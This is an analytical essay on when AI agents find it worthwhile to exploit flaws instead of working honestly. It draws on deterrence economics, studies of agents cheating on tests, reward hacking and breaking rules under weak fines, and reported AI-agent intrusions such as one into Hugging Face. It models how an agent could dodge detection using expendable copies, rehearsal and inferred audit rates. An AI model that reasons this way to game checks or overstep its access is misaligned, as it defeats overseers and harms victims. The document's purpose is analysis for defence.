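Real cases had appeared by the autumn of 2026. In *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*, Shao (2026) says the report describes attackers who took the data of roughly 200 customers of a software provider while AI agents did nearly all the work. In October, *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that one hacker had used autonomous agents to breach more than 100 company websites, and gave the cost as $50. Even if $50 covered only one site, it would buy very little of a skilled person's time. Neither case shows how many of the victims human attackers would have left alone, but both fit the prediction that attackers can now target many victims and still give each one individual attention.

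Some steps may still depend on human labour. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* describes hackers who launch so many attacks with AI that they don't have time to collect the ransoms. Herley's argument would predict this if breaking in became easy before cashing out did. AI may also make cashing out easier. In another test by Carlini and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet navigated a real bank's website and filled in a $500 transfer, for about $3 of computing. The bank would have asked the account holder to confirm a payment to a new recipient, so the test doesn't show that a thief would have got the money.

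Attackers may also want a target of little value because it can give them access to more valuable ones. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* warns that a badly maintained device or web service can let intruders into more sensitive parts of a network. Florêncio and Herley had doubted a similar claim about email accounts, arguing that some let a thief reset a bank password, but finding them takes more work than the few successes are worth. That objection depends on how much work it takes to check each account, so it weakens as AI agents make checking easier.

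### The agent's best honest route

Whether an exploit is worth using also depends on what else the attacker could do. One reason Murphy and Stone give for the shortage of skilled criminals is that software companies pay well for the same skills. An AI agent has no salary to give up, but it can usually try to do its task honestly. If it cares only about the result, it does better to exploit a flaw when

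- gain from the exploit − cost of the exploit > value of the best honest route.

The gain from an exploit is the value of success multiplied by the chance that the exploit works. Its downsides include the time and computing power it uses and the risk of detection. The value of the honest route is also measured after subtracting its downsides, and it can't fall below zero if the agent is free to give up.

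Suppose success is worth 100 points. An exploit works 60% of the time and uses up 20 points, so it is worth 40 points on average. Honest work uses up 5 points.

| Chance that honest work succeeds | Value of the honest route | Value of the exploit | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85 | 40 | Honest work |
| 50% | 45 | 40 | Honest work |
| 20% | 15 | 40 | Exploit |
| 0% | 0 (the agent gives up) | 40 | Exploit |

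The flaw, the exploit and its cost are the same in every row. The exploit isn't worth using, even if it is free, when honest work succeeds 90% of the time. When the task is impossible, the exploit is worth using at any cost below 60 points, three times its actual cost. This fits the experiments in which agents hacked more often as games became harder to win honestly. It is also one reason it matters that OpenAI's agents faced impossible tasks in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

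Whether an exploit is worth using can change during a task. An agent may start with honest work because it expects to succeed, then discover that it can't. The effort it has already spent no longer matters, and an exploit that was worse than honest work at the start becomes the best remaining option. A test that stops before the agent gets stuck would miss this change.

A tireless agent can put more effort into honest work as well as into exploits, so tirelessness doesn't always favour exploitation. If a task is merely tedious, the agent can just do it. Tirelessness favours the exploit when more effort won't make the honest route succeed, for example because the task is impossible or the agent lacks permission to do what the task requires.

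Raising the cost of an exploit therefore works better on some agents than on others. If defenders raise it from 20 to 50 points, the exploit is worth only 10. An agent with a 20% chance of honest success would switch to honest work, which is worth 15, but an agent with an impossible task would still use the exploit. Developers could also make honesty more valuable. If an agent earned 45 points for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, reporting would be worth more than the original exploit, which is worth 40. That incentive disappears if the scoring system gives an honest report zero points, the same as giving up.

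The comparison shows which choice is better for the agent, but an agent may not choose that way. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, never copied an accepted cheat in Vaid's experiments, although it could easily have done so. An agent that treats a rule as binding may leave a useful exploit alone, and one that misjudges its chances may use an exploit that isn't worth the effort. The usability objection is therefore strongest for an agent that weighs the effort an exploit takes and has a good honest alternative, and weakest for one that has no reason to save effort and can't succeed honestly.

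## Detection, penalties and actions that cannot be undone

An exploit that beats honest work may still be a bad choice if someone is likely to notice it. The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. For an agent choosing between an exploit and honest work, this adds one term to the earlier comparison. The agent does better to use the exploit when

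- gain from the exploit − cost of the exploit − d × L > value of the best honest route,

where d is the chance that somebody catches the agent and L is what the agent then loses.

In the earlier example, the exploit was worth a net 40 points. The table shows how large L must be for honest work to be the better choice.

| Chance that honest work succeeds | Value of the honest route | L needed if d = 10% | L needed if d = 50% |
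|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | None | None |
| 20% | 15 | Over 250 | Over 50 |
| 0% | 0 | Over 400 | Over 80 |

An agent with an impossible task needs the largest penalty. At a 10% detection rate, it must stand to lose more than four times what success is worth.

Penalties deter less if honest agents sometimes receive them too. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models an audit whose probability of wrongly flagging an honest applicant is α times its probability of catching a cheat, where α is between 0 and 1. In the comparison above, the honest route would lose α × d × L, so the penalty would favour honesty by only (1 − α) × d × L. If α is 0.2, the penalty loses a fifth of its deterrent effect.

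Only the product of d and L appears in the inequality, so a 1% chance of losing 5,000 points should deter as well as a 50% chance of losing 100. Becker pointed out that this holds only for offenders who are indifferent to risk. Those who like risk respond more to the chance of punishment, and those who dislike it respond more to the size. Catching people costs money, while a fine mostly transfers it, so the cheapest way to deter offenders who are indifferent to risk is to check very rarely and punish very harshly. That would suit an AI developer with few reviewers and millions of agent runs.

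The inequality assumes that the agent considers the loss and estimates the risk correctly, and that somebody catches the agent in time. Each assumption can fail for an AI agent.

### Penalties during training

During training, a penalty has a clear meaning even if the model doesn't mind anything. A low score makes the response that earned it less likely, and Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, use the word "incentive" only in this sense. They model a solver, which answers questions, and an auditor, which decides whether to check the answers. Training pushes the solver towards good behaviour when

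- audit rate × penalty gap > benefit of misbehaving,

where the penalty gap is the difference between the solver's reward for good behaviour and its reward when an audit catches it misbehaving. This is Becker's condition in another form.

However, the auditor is also learning. It earns a reward for each catch and pays for each check, so it has less reason to check once the solver behaves well, and misbehaviour then pays again. Neither has a reason to change when

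- audit rate = benefit of misbehaving ÷ penalty gap,
- rate of good behaviour = (reward for a catch − cost of a check) ÷ (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm).

The penalty gap appears only in the first equation, so making it ten times as large would cut the audit rate to a tenth and leave the rate of misbehaviour unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues note that training doesn't generally settle at this point, so they use a separate program to keep adjusting the rewards as the two models learn. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced hallucinations on programming problems by up to 52%. For developers, harsher penalties may achieve little if they lead to fewer checks.

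### Frequent small fines and rare large ones

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested whether only the expected fine matters, this time with fixed audit rates. They trained a language model to get high scores from a reward model, a program that scores responses according to what people are likely to prefer. The reward model was small and overrated some features, such as formatting, so a response could score higher than its quality justified.

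In an audit, the researchers replaced this score with the average score from two larger, more accurate reward models. They also penalized the response if the small reward model had overrated it by more than a set tolerance. They chose audits at random and varied the audit rate, adjusting the size of the penalty so that the two multiplied to 1. After 600 training steps, two other language models compared the trained model's responses to 300 prompts with those it gave before this training.

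| Share of responses audited | Size of fine | How often judges preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| 5% | None | 68.0% |
| All | None | 75.7% |

Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large fines, which were barely better than no audits. When the expected fine was held constant, the judges' preference for the trained model rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (error range 1.6 to 6.5 points).

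Wang, Du and colleagues attribute part of this to noise in training. Each step used 512 responses, so a 2% audit rate covered about ten of them. About one response in ten exceeded the tolerance at the start of training, so roughly one response per step received a fine, compared with about ten at the 20% rate. The rare fines were so large that a few responses dominated each update. As with rewards, models seem to learn little from penalties they rarely receive.

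Frequent audits also give the model an accurate score more often, which would improve its responses even without fines. In the row with 5% audits and no fine, accurate scores alone added 1.4 points. Adding fines raised the gain to 4.3 points, so fines account for about two-thirds of the improvement at that rate. The researchers did not run this comparison at 20%.

Rare severe audits did reduce the share of the model's gain in score that had no real quality behind it, from 41% to 20%. But the audits partly trained the model on that measure, so the researchers relied on the judges instead. The model had only 1.7 billion parameters, and the fines were not for breaking into anything. The experiment is good evidence against cutting the audit rate and raising the fine during training, but weak evidence about a capable agent that can read about a penalty and reason about it.

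### Agents that read about a fine

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested agents of the second kind. They asked twelve language models to choose a company's printer toner supplier, a purchase covered by an environmental regulation. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200. An uncertified one was faster and better and charged $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

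Some instructions included a fine of $2,400 and described an audit as "unlikely", while others included a fine of $7,200 and described an audit as "likely". The smaller fine is worth risking unless an audit is certain, but the larger one is not worth risking if the chance of an audit is above one in three.

When the instructions stated the rule as a command and didn't mention enforcement, ten of the twelve models always complied. Adding the small fine lowered Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100% to 34%, and the large fine restored it to 100%. Gemma 4's compliance fell from 100% to 48% with the small fine, but five models stayed at 100%. The inequality can't explain these falls, because even a small fine makes a violation less attractive than it would be without one. Okamoto and colleagues compare the falls to the results of a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children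 late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for instead of something forbidden.

In this experiment, the company would pay the fine, not the model. An agent can therefore respond to a penalty without fearing for itself, provided it takes its user's losses into account. This partly answers the question of what an AI agent has to lose, but not for an agent that disregards its user's interests.

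The models also judged risk poorly. With a neutrally worded rule and the small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time. When it was also told that another company had been fined, it complied 92% of the time, although one fined company is weak evidence about how often audits happen. A message about an urgent deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less. Each combination had at most 25 trials, so individual percentages are rough, but changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

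An agent may also infer its risk of being caught from experience. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector can carry out audits. After long enough without an audit, the firm concludes that the inspector probably can't, and breaking the rules becomes profitable even if the inspector is trying as hard as possible. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), language models responded strongly when researchers spelled out the audit incentives, and more weakly when the models played repeated rounds with feedback. Developers who audit often but never tell the agent may therefore deter it less than the true audit rate would suggest.

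#### A warning without a penalty

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested the effect of telling agents that someone would check their work. Each of its 20 programming tasks had one test that contradicted the written specification, so an agent could pass every test only by cheating. In half of the runs, the instructions included a warning that a human auditor would review every file change.

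In the planned analysis of five models, the warning cut the odds of cheating by an estimated 40%, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out no effect. Two of the five, both Claude models, never cheated, with or without the warning. The table shows the other three, plus two models added later, with 60 runs in each cell.

| Model | Cheated without the warning | Cheated with the warning |
|---|---|---|
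| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |

With the warning, DeepSeek's reasoning mentioned possible detection in 53% of the runs where it cheated, up from 18%, and Qwen's did in 62%, up from 17%. But both models cheated about as often as before. The warning mentioned no penalty, so d may have gone up while L stayed at zero. A threat of shutdown, meant to pressure the agents to pass the tests, didn't change how often they cheated either.

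A clear instruction worked much better than the warning. Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification took priority over a conflicting test and that reporting the conflict was acceptable. None of the seven models then cheated in 280 runs, whereas the five that had cheated before did so in 88% of the comparable runs. Much of the cheating therefore seems to have come from unclear priorities, and a penalty is a poor remedy for that. However, clear instructions require whoever writes them to foresee the conflict. Disapproval alone may not be enough either, since cheating spread in Vaid's experiments even where a reviewer had rejected it.

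### Using a secret flaw can destroy it

An agent can lose an exploit by using it, even if nobody punishes the agent. If the exploit relies on a zero-day flaw, the attack may give the software's maintainers the information they need to fix it. Security people call this burning the flaw. Geer and Callas (2017) point out in *To Burn or Not to Burn* that exposing one group's tools also burns them for every other group that holds the same ones. If copies of one AI model tend to find the same flaws, one careless copy could cause all of them to lose a way in. An agent would hold back for that reason only if it took the other copies' losses into account.

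Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, worked out when the owner of a secret flaw should use it. They call the chance that the flaw still works next year if the owner leaves it alone its persistence, P. The chance that it still works next year if the owner uses it is its stealth, S. The stakes vary from year to year, so the owner sets a threshold and uses the flaw only when the stakes reach it. If this happens in a share u of years, with average stakes of G, the value of the flaw is

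- u × G ÷ (1 − wP + u × w × (P − S)),

where w is the value today of one unit of gain next year. A low threshold makes u larger, because the owner uses the flaw more often, but it lowers G.

Suppose a die roll sets each year's stakes, from 1 to 6, and w is 0.9. The best threshold depends on both chances of survival.

| Chance that the flaw survives a year unused | Chance that it survives a year in which it is used | Lowest stakes at which to use it |
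|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1 |
| 80% | 70% | 1 |
| 80% | 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 10% | 3 |
| 100% | 50% | 4 |

Waiting makes sense for a flaw that will last if left alone but probably won't survive an attack, and even more so if very high stakes are rare. Stuxnet, the sabotage program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, was the opposite case. It relied on four zero-days, any of which someone might have fixed, but it was hard to detect and went unnoticed for 17 months. Under the model, the best choice is to use such a weapon at once, as its owners apparently did. The model depends on quantities that are hard to measure, so its thresholds are best read as showing the direction of each effect. *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, by Paulson and Griffin, proposes an alternative with fewer such quantities.

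In the model, an AI agent that cares only about its present task has a w of zero, which leaves a value of u × G. That value is highest when the agent uses the flaw whatever the stakes, so the prospect of losing the flaw by using it does not deter the agent. An agent with lasting goals has a reason to wait, so a period without attacks is weak evidence that it has no usable exploit.

Axelrod and Iliev put P, the chance that an unused flaw stays usable, close to 1 for browser flaws, because other people independently found only 3% to 5% of them within three years. If the spread of AI bug-finding now helps defenders find old flaws faster, P falls, and anyone holding an unused flaw has more reason to use it soon.

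### Free failures in a simulator

Failed landings cost Feldt's algorithm nothing, whereas the number of tries an agent can make in the real world depends on how soon somebody notices a failure. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability s and that each failure leads to capture with probability d. After a failure that nobody notices, the agent is back where it started. Its chance of succeeding before capture, Q, therefore satisfies

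- Q = s + (1 − s)(1 − d) × Q,

which gives

- Q = s ÷ (s + (1 − s)d).

| Chance of success per try (s) | d = 0 | d = 1% | d = 10% | d = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| 10% | 100% | 92% | 53% | 18% |
| 50% | 100% | 99% | 91% | 67% |

In a simulator, a failed try carries no risk of capture, so an agent that keeps trying will eventually succeed, however small its chance of success on each try. If that chance is 1% and each failure carries a 10% risk of capture, the agent succeeds only 9% of the time. This is a reason to doubt inferences from simulators to the real world even when the real system has exactly the same flaws as the simulator, because the risk of capture could make it far harder to exploit.

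An agent that minds capture may not even start. If success is worth V and capture costs L, and other costs and the honest route are left aside, trying is worthwhile only when

- V ÷ L > (1 − s)d ÷ s.

With s at 1% and d at 50%, an attempt is worthwhile only if the gain from success is at least about 50 times the loss from capture. If s rises to 50%, the gain needs to be only half the loss. The chance of success per try can therefore affect an agent's decision as much as the size of the penalty.

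#### Rehearsal

An agent can raise s, its chance of success per attempt, by practising on its own copy of the target, as ExploitGym's agents could. On that copy, d, the chance that a failure leads to capture, is close to zero. If practice raises s from 1% to 50%, and half of all failures on the real target lead to capture, the chance of success before capture rises from 2% to 67%. This considerably weakens the usability objection for widely available software, which an agent can download and run.

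Rehearsal helps less when the copy differs from the real system. An exploit might work 90% of the time if the target is set up like the copy and never otherwise, with the two cases equally likely. Its average success rate would be 45%. When d is 50%, the formula gives a 62% chance of success before capture at that rate, but the true chance is 47%, because the exploit fails every time if the set-up differs. A bank's internal network or an employee's reaction to a suspicious request is much harder to copy than a web browser, so the first live attempt may still be the first real test.

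#### Expendable copies

Capture may also stop only one copy of an agent, so how defenders respond to a capture can matter as much as their chance of making one. If ten copies each have an independent 9% chance of success before capture, at least one succeeds about 62% of the time. If defenders respond to the first capture by stopping all ten copies or fixing the flaw they share, the chance stays at about 9%.

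Copies affect the penalty as well as the odds. An imprisoned burglar has no colleague with exactly the same goals who can carry on for him. But if an AI agent cares about a result and not about which copy achieves it, L is small when one copy is shut down and the others continue. L could be large if the whole model is withdrawn.

### Harm that remains after capture

The formula for success before capture assumes that an agent risks capture only when an attempt fails. If defenders have the same chance, d, of noticing a successful attempt, and can cancel its result in time, the agent's chance of success is multiplied by 1 − d, which lowers the 67% after rehearsal to 33%.

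Cancelling the result also works on an agent that penalties don't deter. In the earlier points example, if a review cancels half of the successful exploits before they count, the expected gain from the exploit falls from 60 points to 30. Subtracting the 20 points it uses up leaves 10, so honest work worth 15 points is the better choice even without a penalty.

Many actions can't be undone, such as reading the answers to a test or copying a file. When OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, stopping them afterwards could not undo the entry. The usability objection is stronger when an agent can't take back a failed attempt, but the harm to a victim is often irreversible too.

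Failed attempts can do harm too. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of success per try, and each failure carries a 10% chance of capture and a 5% chance of causing lasting damage. If the agent keeps trying until it succeeds or is caught, it succeeds about 9% of the time but causes lasting damage about 32% of the time. Showing that an exploit would rarely work therefore doesn't show that attempting it would do little harm, or that the agent won't try, since the agent may overestimate its chance of success.

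#### What can be undone

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own state, which its operator can always roll back by deleting part of its record, from the state of the world, which may be impossible to restore. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Someone must have recorded the previous state in full, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A backup meets the first condition, but it doesn't help once a stranger has read a leaked document. Restoring a backup can also do damage, as in their tests, where putting back an old copy of a file erased changes someone else had made since.

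Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that AI agents can use, such as functions for editing files or managing payments. Most of the tools only read information, but the researchers put 115, or 21.5%, in the least reversible class. Their labels are drafts, and a reviewer working with AI suggestions agreed with about half of a sample of 148. The reviewer rated most of the others as harder to undo than the draft labels had.

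Anthropic found that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, according to the software company Cosmic. If actions were independent, that rate would give about a 55% chance of at least one irreversible action in every 100. Few agent systems could repair the consequences. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, describes rollback as the rarest capability it covers, and the ability to reverse outside effects such as payments as rarer still.

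Requiring a person's approval before a risky action avoids the problem of catching the agent too late. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule of this kind on recorded runs. In 29 of them, an attack on the agent had succeeded and they could link an action to it. Their rule would have required approval before the harmful action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. All 11 extra cases came from treating visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data. On ordinary work, each rule would have required approval about 1.6 times per run. The runs had already taken place, so nobody reviewed these actions. A reviewer who approved everything would have stopped none of the attacks.

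## Whether removing flaws closes the last path

Approval rules leave the flaw in place and rely on a careful reviewer. If defenders instead removed every flaw on the agent's path before the agent could use it, the weakest-link argument would fail at its last premise. But defenders don't know which flaw the agent will find.

### One bug against ten thousand

Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* quantifies this difficulty with two invented characters. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer. Brian works for the army and has to find Paddy's way in first. The computer runs Windows 2000, which in the example has a million bugs. A tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular bug.

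With a million bugs to hit, a tester finds some bug about every 1,000 hours. Paddy has a day job and can test for 1,000 hours a year, so he finds one bug a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and control of the commercial laboratories that evaluate software, and he benefits from ten million hours of testing a year. He finds 10,000 bugs. But that is only 1% of the million, so there is a 99% chance that he has missed Paddy's. (Anderson prints 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would take 100 million hours. The correction makes Brian's position worse.)

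Brian would need about three billion hours, or 300 years at his current rate, to have a 95% chance of already knowing the bug Paddy finds. Paddy can use any bug, but Brian has to find the same one Paddy does.

Anderson considered several ways Brian might escape this problem. One is that perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. Paddy would then need about 100,000 hours to find a useful one, so he would have to recruit about 100 people or trade bugs with other attackers. But Brian's chance of having found the bug Paddy uses would still be 1%. A hundredfold drop in flaw density helps Brian only by making more work for Paddy, and AI agents could do that work at low cost.

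Defenders can also remove many bugs at once. If half of the critical bugs are stack overflows, in which a program writes too much data into a fixed space, a better compiler (the program that turns source code into software) might eliminate them all without anyone having to find each one. Google's use of Rust in Android is an example of this approach. But the other half would remain, and Paddy's group would need only twice as long to find one.

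Anderson's last suggestion was to make the security-critical part of a system small enough for testers to find all its bugs. He doubted that this would happen soon, because software companies compete for developers and the change would make applications harder to write. Paddy's advantage depends on there being far more bugs than anyone can find, which is no longer true where engineers can make that part small enough.

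### Does finding flaws use up the supply?

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla asked whether searching for vulnerabilities makes software measurably safer. If repairs were depleting a program's vulnerabilities, people should find fewer of them as the program ages. Rescorla looked for this decline in a US government index of vulnerabilities from May 2003.

The data covered four operating system releases in detail, including Windows NT 4.0 with 111 vulnerabilities and Solaris 2.5.1 with 106. None showed a clear decline in discoveries over its life. When Rescorla grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the software, there was a clear decline for 1999 but not for 1997, 1998 or 2000. The analysis most favourable to depletion used all the data and ignored biases that exaggerate the decline. Its fitted curve implies that people find half of the vulnerabilities within about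 2.8 years. (Rescorla gives 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another.)

These results show no obvious improvement after years of repairs, but the supply of flaws may still have been shrinking. The samples were small, and Rescorla had no separate measure of how hard people were searching. If more people searched each year, their extra finds could have hidden the decline.

Rescorla also questioned whether defenders should publish the flaws they find. A published fix tells attackers where the flaw is, and many users are slow to install it. Let p be the chance that an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw. Publishing then reduces the harm only if

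- p × (cost of secret attacks + cost of public attacks) > cost of public attacks,

where secret attacks happen before anyone publishes the flaw and public attacks happen afterwards. If secret attacks would cost a quarter as much as public ones, p has to be above 80%. If the supply of flaws is barely shrinking, p is close to zero and publishing does more harm than good. AI may have raised p, since many people can now run the same model on the same code.

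*Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, a later paper by Anderson, uses a model in which some bugs are much harder to hit than others. Testing removes the easy ones first. After t hours of testing and repair, the chance of hitting another bug in the next hour is roughly K ÷ t, where K depends on how good the code was to begin with. If K is 1, then after a million hours of testing, the next bug takes about another million hours to find.

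The K ÷ t rule is better news for defenders than the story of Paddy and Brian, in which all bugs are equally hard to hit and Brian's first ten million hours increase the time Paddy needs by only about 1%. Under the rule, doubling total testing doubles the time an attacker needs. Repairs never close the last path, but they steadily increase the time needed to find it, which is what someone who holds the usability objection would hope for.

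Anderson thought Rescorla's data fitted this slow improvement. But the rule assumes that engineers fix bugs as soon as they find them and that attackers search no better than testers. Anderson noted that hostile testers are often much better than paid ones. New code also brings new bugs, so a company that adds features quickly enough can cancel out the gains from its repairs.

### When both sides search harder

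If AI makes searching cheaper for everyone, both attackers and defenders will find more flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled what happens next. Suppose that a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. The defender fixes everything on its list. If the two lists are unrelated, the number of flaws that only the attacker knows is, on average,

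- A × (N − D) ÷ N.

If a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each have the same independent chance, x, of finding each one, the attacker will find an average of 100 × x × (1 − x) usable flaws that the defender misses.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Average number only the attacker knows | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% |
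| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

When the attacker and defender each find few of the flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so more searching by both mostly increases the number known only to the attacker. Once each finds more than half, more searching reduces that number, because the defender has already fixed most of what the attacker discovers. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this with defending a border, where an invader can break through the gaps left by a small army until the army is large enough to cover the whole line.

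Rescorla's pessimism fits the top of the table, where a defender who finds another flaw hardly ever takes one away from the attacker. It conflicts with the model only over what happens when searching becomes much more thorough.

The weakest-link view holds surprisingly far down the table. Raising the share of flaws each side finds from 50% to 99% cuts the number known only to the attacker by 96%, but the chance that there is at least one is still 63%, the same as when both sides had found almost nothing. The defender has to find about 99.95% of the 100 flaws to bring that chance below 5%. In a system with 10,000 flaws, finding even 99.9% would leave the attacker with about ten.

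However, the two sides may not be equally good at finding flaws. If the defender finds 99% of the 100 flaws and the attacker only 10%, the attacker knows an average of 0.1 flaws that the defender missed, and has a 10% chance of knowing any. Repairs can therefore stop a weak attacker long before they stop one as capable as the defender.

#### Finding the same flaws

The model assumes that the flaws each side finds are independent of those the other finds. If each side finds 50 of the 100 flaws, this leaves the attacker with 25 on average. If the defender also finds 40 of the attacker's 50, ten are left, and if the lists are identical, none are. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that the flaws found by automated tools may overlap more than those found by people, which would help defenders. The overlap between models on ExploitGym also suggests this, although that benchmark measures exploiting flaws,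 not discovering them.

Defenders can also pool their discoveries. If three defenders each find 90% of the flaws, and the flaws they miss are independent, together they would find 99.9%. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, counts this sharing as an advantage for defence, because a discovery by one AI system can quickly reach everyone who uses the software. But three copies of the same model would probably miss many of the same flaws. The similarity that helps a defender match an attacker therefore makes additional defenders less useful.

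The model also assumes that no new flaws appear during the search. If each new release adds ten flaws and the company catches 90% of them before shipping, each release still reaches users with one new unknown flaw on average. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that defenders win in the long run if their tools can find the large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

### Searches that run dry

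Whether a defender can get anywhere near 99.9% depends partly on how quickly the search slows down. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, described this with

- finds per week = C × t^(−α),

where t is the number of weeks, C is the initial rate and α measures how quickly finds become rarer. If α is above 1, the total levels off. If it is below 1, the total keeps growing, although ever more slowly.

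α was between 2 and 4 for simple fuzzers and about 0.4 for groups of people reporting bugs for rewards. The table uses the study's estimates of C, with α set to 3 for the fuzzer. The estimates come from different programs, so only the rates of decline are comparable.

| Week of the search | Fuzzer, finds per week | People, finds per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 2.4 |
| 52 | Under 0.001 | 1.2 |
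| 520 | Practically 0 | 0.5 |

After ten weeks, the fuzzer has found almost everything it will ever find, so a defender who runs it before release can leave little for an attacker with the same fuzzer to find. But an attacker who searches the way people do would still be finding about one flaw every two weeks after ten years.

Lohn and Jackson concluded that faster searching helps defence, while more creative searching may help attackers by producing a steady flow of flaws for defenders to handle. They acknowledge that a real program has a finite number of flaws. If creative searchers could find them all, the paper's advice may be right for the early years and wrong later. Knowing the α of current AI models would help settle this, but the study predates those models.

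### From sparse to dense searching

Chauvin, who had assessed Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities with the research group Epoch AI, argues in the 2026 essay *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that AI has already changed how defenders can search for flaws. Chauvin describes earlier searches as sparse. Skilled people were scarce, so attackers and defenders each examined a small part of the world's software and rarely found the same flaws. AI can examine far more code with little preparation, which makes dense searches possible. If defenders find nearly all the flaws, attackers run out of zero-days.

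Chauvin estimates that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, found 70–80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed. One reason is that severe vulnerabilities are often easy to recognise once someone reads the right part of the code. Many of the programs had never had a thorough review, so many of the flaws the model found were easy to find. Chauvin therefore expects no later model to find as many old flaws. This has been true of Firefox so far, where GPT-6 Cyber found far fewer flaws than Mythos had.

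In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, removing 70–80% of flaws is past the point where more searching by both sides starts to favour defence, but an attacker could still find a flaw to exploit. If a program had 100 severe flaws, 20 to 30 would remain. An attacker with a 5% chance of finding each one would have a 64% to 79% chance of finding at least one. The true chance is probably lower for an attacker using the same AI model as the defenders, because that model already missed these flaws. It could be higher for an attacker who has a better model or searches where the defenders' tools don't reach.

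The estimate is Chauvin's best guess, and it covers only code that the model reviewed. An agent may choose to exploit a program that nobody has reviewed.

#### A repair that nobody has installed

Chauvin's main caveat is that finding a flaw doesn't protect people who don't install the fix. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, so each fix exposes users who haven't updated. Some industrial equipment and household devices rarely or never receive updates. Chauvin expects defenders to win eventually but predicts a difficult 2026 and 2027.

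Lohn and Jackson estimate that about half of computers have a typical fix after 100 days. In their model, a quarter still lack it after 200 days. If a company has ten computers that update independently, the chance that at least one is still vulnerable is 99.9% after 100 days and 94% after 200. Computers in one company often update together, which would lower both figures. But the Equifax breach shows how much one forgotten application can matter.

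If computers installed fixes five times as fast, only about 3% would lack the fix after 100 days, and the chance that at least one of the company's ten computers lacked it would fall from 99.9% to 27%. Writing fixes faster would help less, because about 80% of vulnerabilities already have a fix on the day they become public. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the research, therefore recommends prioritizing technology that helps users install fixes. For vulnerabilities that defenders already know about, whether a path stays open often depends more on how soon the slowest user installs the fix than on how well anyone searches for flaws.

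### Waiting to see what breaks

Since defenders can't fix everything at once, they might save money by letting attackers show them what to fix. Böhme and Moore (2010) modelled this as an iterated weakest link. A defender faces 25 threats and can pay to block any of them. In each round, the attacker uses the cheapest unblocked attack if it is profitable. The defender has only a rough idea of what each attack costs, and so may be wrong about which link is weakest.

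When British banks replaced signatures with PINs for card payments, fraud in shops fell, but criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases that didn't require the physical card. AI agents can adapt similarly. In the experiments with judges, after the researchers masked a model's usual trick, the model soon learned another. The agents that entered Hugging Face in July 2026 found a second flaw after the first was fixed.

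In Böhme and Moore's example, the asset is worth $1 million and each successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The cheapest attack is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, and each one after it $1,000 more than the last. If attackers gain what the defender loses, 11 attacks at least break even. A defender who knew the exact costs would block those 11 and ignore the other 14. The table shows the best choice when the defender is less certain, and the share of rounds with an attack.

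| Uncertainty about the costs | If the defender can act only at the start | If the defender can add defences later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 defences, no attacks | 11 defences at first, no attacks |
| 1 | 12 defences, attacks in 2.4% of rounds | 9 at first, attacks in 6.1% |
| 4 | No defences, attacks in every round | 7 at first, attacks in 15.7% |
| 8 | No defences, attacks in every round | 3 at first, attacks in 32.7% |

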